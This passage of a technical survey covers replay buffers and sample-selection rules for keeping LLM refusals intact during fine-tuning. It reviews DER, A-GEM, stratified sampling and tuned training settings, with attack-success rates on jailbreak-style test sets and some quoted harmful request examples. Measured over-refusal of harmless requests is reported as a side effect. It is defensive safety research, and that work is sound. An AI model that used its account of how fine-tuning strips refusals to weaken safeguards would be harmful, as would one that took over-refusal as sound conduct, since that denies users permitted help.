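A replay buffer stands in for all the old data. If there are $N$ old examples and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, the trainer wants to keep the average loss $R$ low but can compute only $\hat R$, the average over the $M$ examples in the buffer $B$:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in B}\ell_i(\theta)$$

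With random sampling, every example has probability $M/N$ of being in the buffer. The expected value of $\hat R$ is therefore $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{M}{N}\ell_i$, which equals $R$. Any one buffer may give an estimate that is too high or too low, but these errors average to zero. The same holds for gradients, so on average a random buffer pushes the weights in the direction that the full old data would.

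Suppose that 90% of the old examples are easy, with a loss of 0.1, and 10% are hard, with a loss of 2.0. The average loss over all the old examples is then 0.29. The average over a random buffer of 100 examples will typically differ from this by about 0.06, and the average over a random buffer of 500 by about 0.03. A buffer that holds only the hardest examples has an average loss of 2.0, and making it bigger doesn't bring that average closer to 0.29 until the hard examples run out.

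The choice of buffer determines which updates look acceptable. If a tenth of the examples are hard, an update that lowers the loss on them by 0.1 and raises it on the easy ones by 0.05 increases the average loss by 0.035. The model is worse overall, but its loss on a buffer of hard examples has improved.

$\hat R$ is unbiased only for weights that don't depend on which examples were drawn. Once the model has trained on the buffer for a while, it fits those examples better than the ones left out, so the buffer's loss is too low. A guarantee therefore has to hold for all weights that training might reach.

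Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, prove a guarantee of this kind. Their trainer has stored $s_t$ examples from each earlier task $t$ and now minimises the average loss on the new task plus the average loss on each stored set. If $\bar w$ is the result, then with high probability

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_t(\bar w)\big]\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t^{*}+\zeta(m_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\zeta(s_t)$$

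The left side is the expected loss on fresh examples, summed over all $T$ tasks. On the right, $c_t^*$ is the lowest loss any weights could achieve on task $t$, $m_T$ is the number of new examples, and $\zeta(s)$ is an error term proportional to $\sqrt{n/s}$, ignoring logarithms, where $n$ is the number of weights. The bound depends on how many examples the trainer stored per task, but not on which ones. Peng and colleagues point out that this fits the results on text classification, where reservoir sampling and naive random kept similar numbers per task but mostly different examples, and scored about the same.

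The proof needs several assumptions:

- Some single setting of the weights is the best possible for every task at once.
- Each task's examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The weights stay within a fixed range, and a small change in them can't change the loss abruptly.
- Training finds the true minimum of the replay loss.

The first assumption is plausible when someone fine-tunes a safe model on maths, because a model can both solve equations and refuse to help with fraud. It fails if the new data contains harmful answers. The last assumption is unrealistic for any large network.

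A bigger problem is that $\zeta$ is small only if the stored examples far outnumber the weights being trained. With 500 examples, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, even for LoRA.

The theorem also supports random sampling without showing that a selective rule must do worse. It holds whichever examples are stored, as long as the choice ignores their content. If the trainer keeps the examples with the highest loss, they are no longer independent draws from the task's distribution, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Peng and colleagues think selection could still help when a dataset contains examples from outside its main distribution.

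### Where the argument breaks down

An unbiased estimate of $R$ can be the wrong goal, because a class as rare as C in the three-class pool hardly affects $R$. A random buffer can therefore give a good estimate of $R$ even when the model fails completely on that class.

Very small buffers are another exception, because random samples are representative on average but a single small one may not be. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) found that reservoir sampling worked best overall, but that rules guaranteeing every class a place did better when the buffer held fewer than about three examples per class. The paper proposes a hybrid that starts with reservoir sampling and switches to a ring buffer once any class is down to its last stored example.

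The argument also assumes that the model will receive the same kind of data that is in the pool. If it receives a different kind, a random buffer will still represent the pool, but not the data the model receives.

All three exceptions can apply to safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer holds 350 harmful requests. If these were chosen at random, a harm category that makes up 0.5% of the harmful requests in the pool would get fewer than two places on average, and none in about 17% of buffers. A developer also can't dismiss a category because it is rare, since requests for help with a biological weapon may be a tiny share of the pool and still matter more than anything else in it.

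People who want harmful answers look for unusual wordings that get past refusals, so the test distribution will include some wordings that aren't in any pool. Selection can't supply them, but it can give more of the buffer to the stored examples that resemble them most. It can also make things worse, since a buffer that differs from the pool isn't necessarily closer to what attackers will try.

A missing category does little damage, however, if refusal is largely one behaviour shared across categories, as some of Qi and colleagues' results indicate. The case for random sampling would then be stronger than it looks from the arithmetic alone.

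### Selective replay in 2025 and 2026

Selection does better in newer experiments with larger models, but on tasks other than safety it often beats random replay by only a small margin. That margin also tends to shrink when the random buffer gets the same advantages as the selected one.

Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, revived the idea of storing surprising examples. They measure an example's surprise by its average cross-entropy loss per token. Each task gets an equal share of the buffer, filled with its most surprising examples. With the language model T5, this method scored 77.2% on a sequence of four classification tasks, compared with 76.9% for reservoir sampling. On a sequence of fifteen tasks, it scored 72.1%, compared with 69.1% for reservoir sampling.

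The three-point gain looks impressive, but reservoir sampling had no equal shares. The team therefore also tried random examples with equal shares, adding them to the buffer after each task, and compared them with surprising examples added at the same point. These are the results on the fifteen tasks, averaged over nine runs:

| Buffer size | Random, no equal shares | Random, equal shares | Surprising, equal shares |
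|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| 300 | 70.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| 500 | 69.1% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

With 500 stored examples, equal shares and the timing of the additions together add 3.3 points, and selecting by surprise adds another 0.7. Most of the gain seems to come from balance across tasks. Balance probably also explains why surprise did so badly for Araujo and colleagues (who measured it differently), since equal shares stop the newest task from taking over the buffer.

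The advantage of selecting surprising examples grows with buffer size, unlike the advantage of balanced selection on images. A buffer of 150 holds only ten examples per task, and ten extreme examples may represent a task poorly. A hundred per task would include more ordinary examples.

Hazard and colleagues argue that surprising examples have large gradients and so contribute most to the gradient of the old data, and call their rule implicit importance sampling. Real importance sampling gives the favoured examples a lower weight to make up for choosing them more often. Their training procedure has no such weights, so the average over the buffer is still biased. The rule also failed badly when they measured surprise on the label alone. Accuracy on the fifteen tasks fell to 61.2%, probably because a few surprising classes filled the buffer.

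Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, select which stored examples to replay, rather than which examples to store. Their method gives each example a "memory strength" that decays over time, faster when the loss is high, and replays the weak ones more often. A separate schedule decides when to replay and how much. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on general instructions, then school maths, then competition maths. Choosing examples by memory strength, without the schedule, beat uniform replay by 0.7 points on Mistral, 0.4 on Llama and 1.0 on Qwen, averaged over three tests. With the schedule added, the margins were 1.4 to 1.7 points.

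The sampler did better on a longer sequence of eleven tasks, where its average score was higher than uniform replay's by 2.0 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. Much of the Qwen gain came from one test of science questions, ARC, where accuracy rose from 43.2% to 55.7%. Lu and colleagues report these scores without error bars. Buffer size had a larger effect on average than the choice of sampler. Increasing the buffer from 512 to 1,024 stored examples raised average retention by 4.8 or 9.3 points, depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures is used.

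Replaying the old examples most similar to the new data can work worse than replaying random ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAMR*, taught Qwen3-8B a long stream of facts, replaying up to four old ones with each new one. Random replay gave 93.6% correct answers, and replaying the most similar facts gave 80.4%. Their method, which learns when to mix related facts into an otherwise random selection, reached 94.0%. With sixteen replayed facts, random replay scored 97.5%, similarity-based replay 88.0% and their method 98.1%.

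The same method did much better on sequences of different tasks, where it beat random replay by as much as 9.1 points on a programming test. But it can also skip new examples. When Yang and colleagues made it train on every new example and replay old ones uniformly, scores on four tasks fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. These drops are a better guide to the value of selection, though they also include the benefit of skipping repeated examples.

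Selecting old data related to the new task makes more sense when the aim is to learn the new task faster. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, using a reasoning task with only ten new examples. Replaying related tasks raised accuracy by 6.6 points, while uniform replay raised it by less than half as much. Protecting refusals is a different problem because the aim is to preserve old behaviour.

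Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, measure how well old abilities survive. They had Qwen models choose which tasks to replay based on the new task. A model with 4 billion weights preserved more of its old abilities this way than with random choice, but smaller models did not.

There is less evidence for tasks where the model writes longer text. *SPRInG* (2026) adapts a model to individual users' writing and compares several rules for choosing which examples to keep in the buffer. When models for 20 users wrote abstracts, word overlap with the real abstracts was 0.351 when the buffer kept the highest-scoring examples and 0.335 when it kept random ones. Under another setting, the overlaps were 0.350 and 0.345, respectively.

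## A safety buffer for a single fine-tuning run

Early work added randomly chosen safety examples to fine-tuning data, and a few hundred made a large difference. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 random questions from an Anthropic collection that hired workers wrote to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, mostly refusals. They then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and trained three base models on the mixture.

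Even 100 safety examples made the responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. General ability held up. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But with 2,000 examples the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless questions of this kind. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models wrongly refuse less often when trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful than when trained on refusal statements.

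The phrasing of the requests also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the questions rewritten as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained only on questions complied more often with harmful instructions. A buffer can therefore cover hundreds of harmful topics but lack examples of a common way of asking about them.

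These base models had no prior safety training, so the experiment shows how few examples can teach refusals but doesn't test how many are needed to preserve them.

### Protecting a model that already refuses

Alssum and colleagues directly tested whether safety training could be preserved. They took the perspective of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The company controls the safety training and the fine-tuning procedure, but customers supply the data, which may include harmful examples.

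The 10,000 examples used to safety-train LLaMA2-7B came from WildJailbreak. The three fine-tuning tasks used 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews and 10,000 pieces of Python code, and each run made three passes over the data. Methods with a buffer got safety examples equal to 5% of the task data, which is 250 each for maths and reviews and 500 for code. The ASR is an average over three collections of harmful requests, as judged by another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B.

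### Dark experience replay

Plain replay adds the cross-entropy on the stored responses to the loss on the new task. Dark experience replay (DER) stores more about each example. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020). Along with a request $x$ and a response $y$, the buffer holds $z$, the logits that the old model produced. For a language model, these are the raw scores of every possible next token. One loss covers both methods:

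$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X),Y\big)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta(x)-z\|_2^2+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Y_r\big)$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits, and the average in the middle term is taken over the buffer. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives plain replay, and setting $\beta=0$ gives DER, which Alssum and colleagues used. When both are above zero, the method is DER++.

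Suppose that only three tokens could begin the response to a harmful request: "I", "Sorry" and "Sure". The old model gives them logits of 4, 3 and −2, which correspond to probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.2%. After some training on maths, the logits are 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. "Sure", the likely start of a harmful answer, has become about fifty times as probable. If the stored refusal starts with "I", the cross-entropy rises only from 0.32 to 0.41. The squared distance between the logits rises from 0 to 11, and "Sure" accounts for 9 of that. (The two losses have different scales, which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have to balance.)

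The two terms also have different starting values. When fine-tuning begins, the model is still the one that produced $z$, so the squared distance is zero and grows only as the model drifts. The cross-entropy starts above zero unless the model already gave the stored refusal a probability of 1, so plain replay keeps training the model to refuse, perhaps more firmly than before.

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so saving the logits for a 100-token refusal means storing 3.2 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, 250 such refusals take 1.6 gigabytes. A trainer can instead keep a copy of the old model and recompute the logits.

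Buzzega and colleagues filled their buffer by reservoir sampling. They improved on plain replay by storing more information about each example rather than by choosing better examples.

### Correcting the gradient

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) uses the buffer to check each update instead of adding a term to the loss. It applies the same limit of 90° between gradients that Aljundi and colleagues used to choose examples. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* as a version of GEM that needs less computation. GEM blocks any update expected to raise the loss on stored examples from any single earlier task, whereas A-GEM checks only the average loss over the whole buffer.

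At each step, the training program computes the gradient $g$ on the new data and a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on a random batch from the buffer. If their dot product is zero or positive, it leaves $g$ alone. If the product is negative, it replaces $g$ with

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

which removes the part of $g$ that conflicts with the buffer. For example, if $g=(3,-1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}}=(0,2)$, the dot product is −2, and the formula adds half of $g_{\text{ref}}$ to $g$ to give $(3,0)$. A small step along the corrected gradient still helps with the new task but leaves the average loss on that batch of stored refusals about where it was.

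A-GEM can therefore stop an update from weakening refusals, but it doesn't push the model back towards refusals that it has already lost. Because it protects only the average, it also allows an update that makes refusals about violence much more probable and refusals about fraud slightly less probable. GEM could prevent this if the trainer treated each harm category as a separate task, but it would require much more computation.

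### Results on three tasks

The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning on harmless data and after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful.

| Method | Maths, harmless | Maths, 10% harmful | Reviews, harmless | Reviews, 10% harmful | Code, harmless | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 6.2% | 78.3% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Plain replay | not tested | 5.8% | not tested | 6.4% | not tested | 7.2% |
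| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 1.6% | 15.0% | 0.4% | 6.8% |

With harmless data, DER and A-GEM preserved nearly all the refusals. The share of maths problems solved was 22.0% with DER and 22.6% with A-GEM, compared with 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. On reviews and code, DER lost one or two points and A-GEM none.

Methods without a buffer did worse. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety, left the ASR at 44.8% after fine-tuning on maths. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which keeps the model's internal states on the new data close to those of the old model, reduced it to 2.7%.

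A-GEM's good result is a little surprising given *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which found that harmless examples whose gradients hardly conflicted with safety did about as much damage as those that conflicted most. If conflict isn't the main cause of the damage, correcting it shouldn't help so much. A-GEM may work well because it checks for conflict at every update, so it can catch conflicts that appear only after training starts.

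In Alssum and colleagues' maths run with 10% harmful data, the buffer held 250 examples and the training data included 500 harmful ones. DER kept the ASR at 2.3%, but with A-GEM it rose to 16.6%. The team attributes this rise to the direct conflict between the harmful answers and the refusals. A-GEM also cannot restore lost refusals, which probably makes the problem worse. With 30% harmful data, DER's ASR was still only 4.8%.

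Plain replay appears only in the harmful experiment, as a baseline called SafeInstr. On maths, it lowered the ASR by 70.9 points, compared with 74.4 for DER. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including refusals in the training data, with a smaller contribution from DER's use of logits. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado later separated the two effects over several consecutive updates.

### Over-refusal and the contents of the buffer

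DER made the model refuse a fair number of harmless requests. In the runs with 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look dangerous after fine-tuning on maths, 8.9% after reviews and 16.1% after code, averaged over three sets of such requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model rarely refused requests of any kind, and it refused about 1% of these harmless ones in each case.

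A better comparison would be the safety-trained model before any fine-tuning, but Alssum and colleagues don't report its over-refusal rate. DER's 14.4% could therefore reflect caution that DER either added or preserved from the safety-trained model.

LwF had a much lower over-refusal rate, 3.0% after maths, with an ASR of 2.7%. However, its reported ASRs are identical in the harmless and harmful experiments on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error. With 20% harmful data, its ASR rose to 55.6%, so it isn't a safe substitute for a buffer anyway.

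The contents of the buffer may explain part of DER's over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues describe it as unsafe prompts with their refusals and don't mention any harmless prompts. Half of their 10,000 safety examples were harmless requests that look dangerous, included to combat over-refusal, but apparently none of these went into the buffer. They also don't state how they chose the 250 examples, though they most likely drew them at random from the harmful half. Replacing a few dozen refusals with harmless requests that look dangerous would be easy to test, and it might help the model more than choosing more carefully among the refusals.

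### Fifty examples instead of 250

Alssum and colleagues also shrank the buffer, again using maths data that was 10% harmful. DER's ASR was 2.3% with 250 stored examples, 2.4% with 150, and 3.5% with 50. The ASR for Lisa, a method that alternates between safety data and the customer's data, rose from 1.8% with 250 examples to 3.1% with 50.

Replaying 50 examples, or 0.5% of the safety pool, removed 73.2 of the 76.7 points of ASR that ordinary fine-tuning produced. Adding another 200 removed only 1.2 more. The small buffer probably works partly because its examples are repeated so often. Three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of five make 3,000 updates. Even if each update replayed only one stored example, the model would train on each of 50 examples 60 times, or on each of 250 examples 12 times.

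This leaves very little for a selection rule to improve. With 250 examples, a perfect choice could lower the ASR by at most 2.3 points. If 50 well-chosen examples worked as well as the original 250, the gain would be 1.2 points. On harmless data, any rule could improve on DER's existing buffer by at most about half a point.

Gains this small are also hard to measure. The three test collections contain roughly 1,200 harmful requests, so a gain of 1.2 points is about 14 answers. Two equally safe models would often differ by half that much by chance, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

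The result fits the idea that refusal is largely one behaviour shared across harm categories. Fifty examples can include only a few from each category, yet they protected refusals on three sets of requests from outside the pool.

### Where selection could still help

DER's average ASR is low, but a model trained with it could still fail completely on a rare category such as biological weapons. Alssum and colleagues don't report results by category, so they can't rule this out.

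Some models also have more room for improvement than LLaMA2-7B. With DER on the maths task, the ASR was 4.0% for Gemma-2B and 7.1% for Mistral-7B.

The quality of the pool may matter most. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added one safety example for every hundred task examples, on seven tasks. When they drew the safety examples at random from BeaverTails, a noisy collection, the average ASR of Llama3-8B-Instruct was 59.2%, compared with 20.2% when they added no safety data. Using their selection rule on the same collection lowered it to 13.7%. With Aegis, a cleaner collection, random examples gave 7.5% and the selection rule 4.3%. A random buffer is a reasonable default only if nearly everything in the pool is worth learning. WildJailbreak is a favourable case because it pairs its harmful requests with detailed refusals.

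### Better training settings instead of safety data

Kim and colleagues question whether a buffer is necessary, arguing that much of the damage comes from poor training settings. Their experiments with Llama-2-7B-Chat included random replay and A-GEM, which allows a direct comparison. Usefulness is scored from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks.

| Method | Extra safety data | ASR after Dolly | Usefulness | ASR after Alpaca | Usefulness |
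|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Tuned settings | No | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |
| Random replay | Yes | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.6% | 3.81 | 2.3% | 4.16 |

Tuned settings did slightly better than random replay on both datasets, without any safety data. A-GEM had the lowest attack success rate but made the model less useful.

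Kim and colleagues attribute this to how far the weights move. A high learning rate and small batches move them further from their starting point than gentler settings do, and refusals seem to break before other abilities. When the team added random noise to the weights, a moderate amount eliminated the refusals, while usefulness declined only slowly.

Weight averaging has the same aim. It keeps a running average of the weights during training:

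$$\theta_{\text{avg},t}=\eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

(The printed formula can't be the whole story. The best results came with $\eta=0.25$, and at that value the original weights would make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. The experiments may have mixed in the original weights in some other way.)

These are strong results for changes that take so little extra work, but the tests used plainly worded requests and counted stock refusal phrases. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, with a judge model scoring the answers, the ASR after Dolly was 57.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 48.9% with tuned settings, 37.3% with weight averaging and 43.9% with A-GEM. No method came close to solving the problem, whether or not it used safety data. Tuned settings and A-GEM also lowered the model's score on harmless look-alikes, from 80.5% to 74.8% and 67.6% respectively.

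Kim and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on ordinary task data mixed with harmful answers, where replay made the biggest difference for Alssum and colleagues. Their closest test was fine-tuning on ten examples that train the model to obey every instruction. Tuned settings cut the ASR in that test from 45.8% to zero, but with so few examples, gentler training may simply have kept the model from learning them.

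The starting model probably matters too. In Kim and colleagues' tests, LoRA alone lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on Dolly to 3.7%. Alssum and colleagues also used LoRA, but their model still answered 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on maths. Kim's team started with Meta's chat model, which had extensive safety training, while Alssum's team used only 10,000 examples to teach a base model to refuse. The tasks and judges also differed, so the gap has several possible causes.

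Gentle training may also offer less protection on larger datasets. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples raised the ASR to up to 85.7%. LoRA and an optimiser that favours flatter regions of the loss both reduced this early damage, but they protected less as the fine-tuning dataset grew. A few safety examples restored the refusals.

Customers may also have a reason to choose riskier settings. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA and found that raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 usually made them better at the task but less safe on most tasks. Mistral-7B, which had the weakest refusals to begin with, became much less safe even at the lower rate.

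A trainer can combine careful settings with a buffer. Anyone comparing selection rules should tune the settings first, because otherwise a rule may get credit for repairing damage that a lower learning rate would have prevented.

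## Balancing safety examples by harm category and response type

Balancing a safety buffer takes more preparation than balancing a set of digits, because someone first has to decide what kind of harm each request involves. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, did this for a public pool of safety examples and then compared random sampling with six other selection rules. Theirs is the most direct test of class-balanced selection for safety. (The same study also appeared as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), with the same results.)

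The team fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, mixed with 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483 published by Bianchi and colleagues. Each run made three passes over the data in batches of 128. With 150 safety examples, an average batch contains about one, and the model trains on each of them only three times.

### Sorting the pool

The pool had no category labels, so Pham and colleagues had a language model assign each example one or more of the 14 harm categories from BeaverTails, a large labelled collection of questions and answers. The categories include hate speech, financial crime and privacy violation. An example about identity theft could count towards two of them, so "equal numbers from each category" is only approximate. The team doesn't report how often the model's labels were right.

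They also used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and refusals, to sort the pool of examples into four types.

| Request | Response | Example from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | "Outline steps to steal from Starbucks", with an apology and a reminder that stealing is wrong |
| Harmful | Safe answer | A request to research religions with customs that others find intolerable, with an even-handed answer |
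| Harmless | Refusal | A request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, with a warning that robbery is illegal |
| Harmless | Answer | "Demonstrate how to cook something", with an offer to help |

Some of this sorting is debatable (the question about religions hardly seems harmful), but it showed that a pool people use as safety data contains harmless requests that were wrongly refused. A random sample will usually include a few of these, and training on them teaches over-refusal.

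Pham and colleagues first tested each type of example by adding 50 random examples of that type alone to the Alpaca data. Over ten random draws, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most, and the models stayed about equally helpful whichever type they were trained on. The team therefore made a second version of each selection rule that chooses only from these refusals.

### The selection rules

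The team uses "stratified sampling" to mean choosing about the same number of examples from each harm category, at random within each category. A buffer of 150 examples would have 10 or 11 from each of the 14 categories.

The centre-based rule, which the team calls prototypical sampling, takes the most typical examples of each category instead. It computes an embedding $E(d)$ for every example $d$ in category $c$ and averages them to find the category's centre:

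$$\bar v_c=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}E(d)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of examples in the category. The rule ranks them by the cosine similarity between $E(d)$ and $\bar v_c$ and keeps the top few. Unlike herding, it scores each example separately, so it can choose five versions of the same request if all five lie near the centre.

A third rule, Cossim, doesn't require labels for the pool. It compares each pool example with BeaverTails examples that each belong to only one category, assigns it to the category with the highest average similarity, and keeps the highest-scoring examples in each category. Because Cossim favors examples that resemble BeaverTails, it may have an advantage on a test made from BeaverTails questions.

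### Results

The main test used 700 harmful BeaverTails requests across the 14 harm categories. A scoring model from Bianchi and colleagues rated each response from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). With no safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

| Selection rule | 50 added | 150 added | 500 added | 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
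| Stratified | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.02 |
| Stratified, refusals only | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |
| Centre-based | 2.06 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Centre-based, refusals only | 2.09 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Cossim | 2.04 | 1.29 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Cossim, refusals only | 2.06 | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding safety examples at all. Adding 150 random examples lowers the score by 0.89, and choosing 150 stratified refusals instead lowers it by another 0.29. This further gain is useful, but judging by the scores for 150 and 250 random examples, a trainer could also get it with about 205 random examples.

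The team also measured the ASR on disguised versions of harmful requests from a separate collection, SALAD-Bench. With 150 examples, the ASR was 27.4% for random sampling, 23.4% for stratified sampling and 20.4% for stratified refusals. With 500, the three were within a point of each other, at 8.7%, 8.4% and 7.8%. SALAD-Bench uses a different and much longer list of categories, so the gains at 150 don't come only from balancing the buffer and the test by the same list.

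### How solid the gain is

The ± figures are confidence intervals, though Pham and colleagues don't give the confidence level. If two averages have margins $a$ and $b$, the margin on their difference is about $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The next table applies this to the harm scores at all seven sizes.

| Examples added | Gain over random: stratified | Gain over random: stratified refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |
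| 100 | 0.02 ± 0.22 | 0.25 ± 0.16 |
| 150 | 0.16 ± 0.13 | 0.29 ± 0.18 |
| 250 | 0.07 ± 0.11 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| 350 | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.03 ± 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.05 |

Stratified refusals beat random sampling by more than the margin up to 250 examples, and after that the gain is too small to tell from chance. Balancing by category without restricting the examples to refusals clearly helps only at 150, the size the paper uses as its main example. It never does worse than random sampling on this test, so it may have a small real effect at other sizes too, but a clear gain at only one of seven sizes is weak evidence.

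The centre-based and Cossim rules have no intervals because they always select the same examples. But training on those examples can still produce the kind of variation that Fraser and colleagues found, and the scores do fluctuate. For Cossim with refusals only, the harm score was 1.39 with 100 examples and 1.44 with 150, although the larger set should contain the smaller one. Cossim's score of 0.47 with 1,000 examples, the best of all, could reflect a real advantage or chance.

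Centre-based selection did better than random sampling with 100 and 150 examples but worse with 350 or more. This would make sense if typical examples are the most useful to learn from first and further examples near the same centre add little.

The gains probably shrink for several reasons. Random samples of 500 rarely miss a category of any size. The pool is also small, so a buffer of 1,000 takes up 40% of it, and two buffers chosen independently would overlap by about 400 examples. At that size, equal shares would require 71 examples per category, which a rare category may not have. The harm score is also already low by 500 examples, which leaves less to gain.

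### Balance or refusals

The best rule for small buffers balances examples by harm category and selects only refusals. The restriction to refusals seems to matter more. Averaged over the seven buffer sizes, balancing by category lowers the harm score by 0.05 and the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points. Then restricting the choice to refusals lowers them by another 0.08 and 2.0 percentage points.

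Even the 0.05 may not come entirely from balance. The labelling model had to assign a harm category to every example in the pool, including requests about cooking. If it left some harmless examples without a category, stratified sampling would have skipped them, and that alone would have put more refusals in the buffer. Comparing random refusals with stratified refusals at every size would settle this, but Pham and colleagues tried random refusals from this pool only in their first test, with 50 examples.

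They ran a second test of refusals with a different pool. They took BeaverTails requests that had received harmful answers and used GPT-4o mini to replace the answers with refusals, producing about 3,000 examples. At every sample size, models trained on samples of these had a lower ASR than models trained on random BeaverTails examples labelled safe. But the two sets also differ in their requests and in the source of their responses, so the result can't be attributed to refusals alone.

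Rewriting the answers cost about $0.70, too little to justify a selection rule just to save 50 examples. A better reason to keep a buffer small is that more safety data can make a model overcautious.

### Teaching refusals or preserving them

Pham and colleagues present their method as a way to prevent catastrophic forgetting, but their main model may have had no safety training to forget. They call it LLaMA 2 7B and cite Meta's base model, not the chat version that Meta trained to refuse. The scores also suggest a base model. With 50 random safety examples, it scored 2.16, close to the 2.09 of the Llama 3 base model, while the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 scored 1.28. If so, most of the experiment measures how well a few examples teach a model to refuse, as Bianchi and colleagues' experiment did.

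A smaller experiment comes closer to testing preservation. The team repeated the comparison on the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which already refuse many harmful requests. With 50 added examples, stratified refusals scored 1.14 against 1.28 for random sampling on Llama, and 1.31 against 1.47 on Qwen. With 100, the scores were 0.70 against 0.83 on Llama, and 0.97 against 1.09 on Qwen. All four gaps are larger than their margins, so careful selection seems to help models that already refuse. There are no scores for these models before fine-tuning or after fine-tuning without safety examples, so it isn't clear how much safety they would have lost. The team also didn't test stratified sampling without the restriction to refusals on these models, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether balance itself helps.

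The effect might disappear if the model trained on the safety examples more often. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, 50 stored examples protected refusals almost as well as 250, but the model probably trained on each of the 50 at least 60 times, compared with three times here. A trainer with 50 examples could try repeating them more often before trying to choose better ones. No experiment has compared selection rules at both levels of repetition.

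An error in the abstract makes the method look ten times as efficient as it is. The abstract reports that "only 0.05%" more data reduces harmfulness by up to 41%, but 0.05% of 20,000 examples is ten, and the smallest number tested was 50. The 41% matches the run in which Cossim chose 100 refusals, or 0.5%, and the harmfulness score fell from 2.37 to 1.39. That reduction is also relative to using no safety data. Compared with using 100 random examples, the reduction is about 24%, from a single run.

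### Quality before balance

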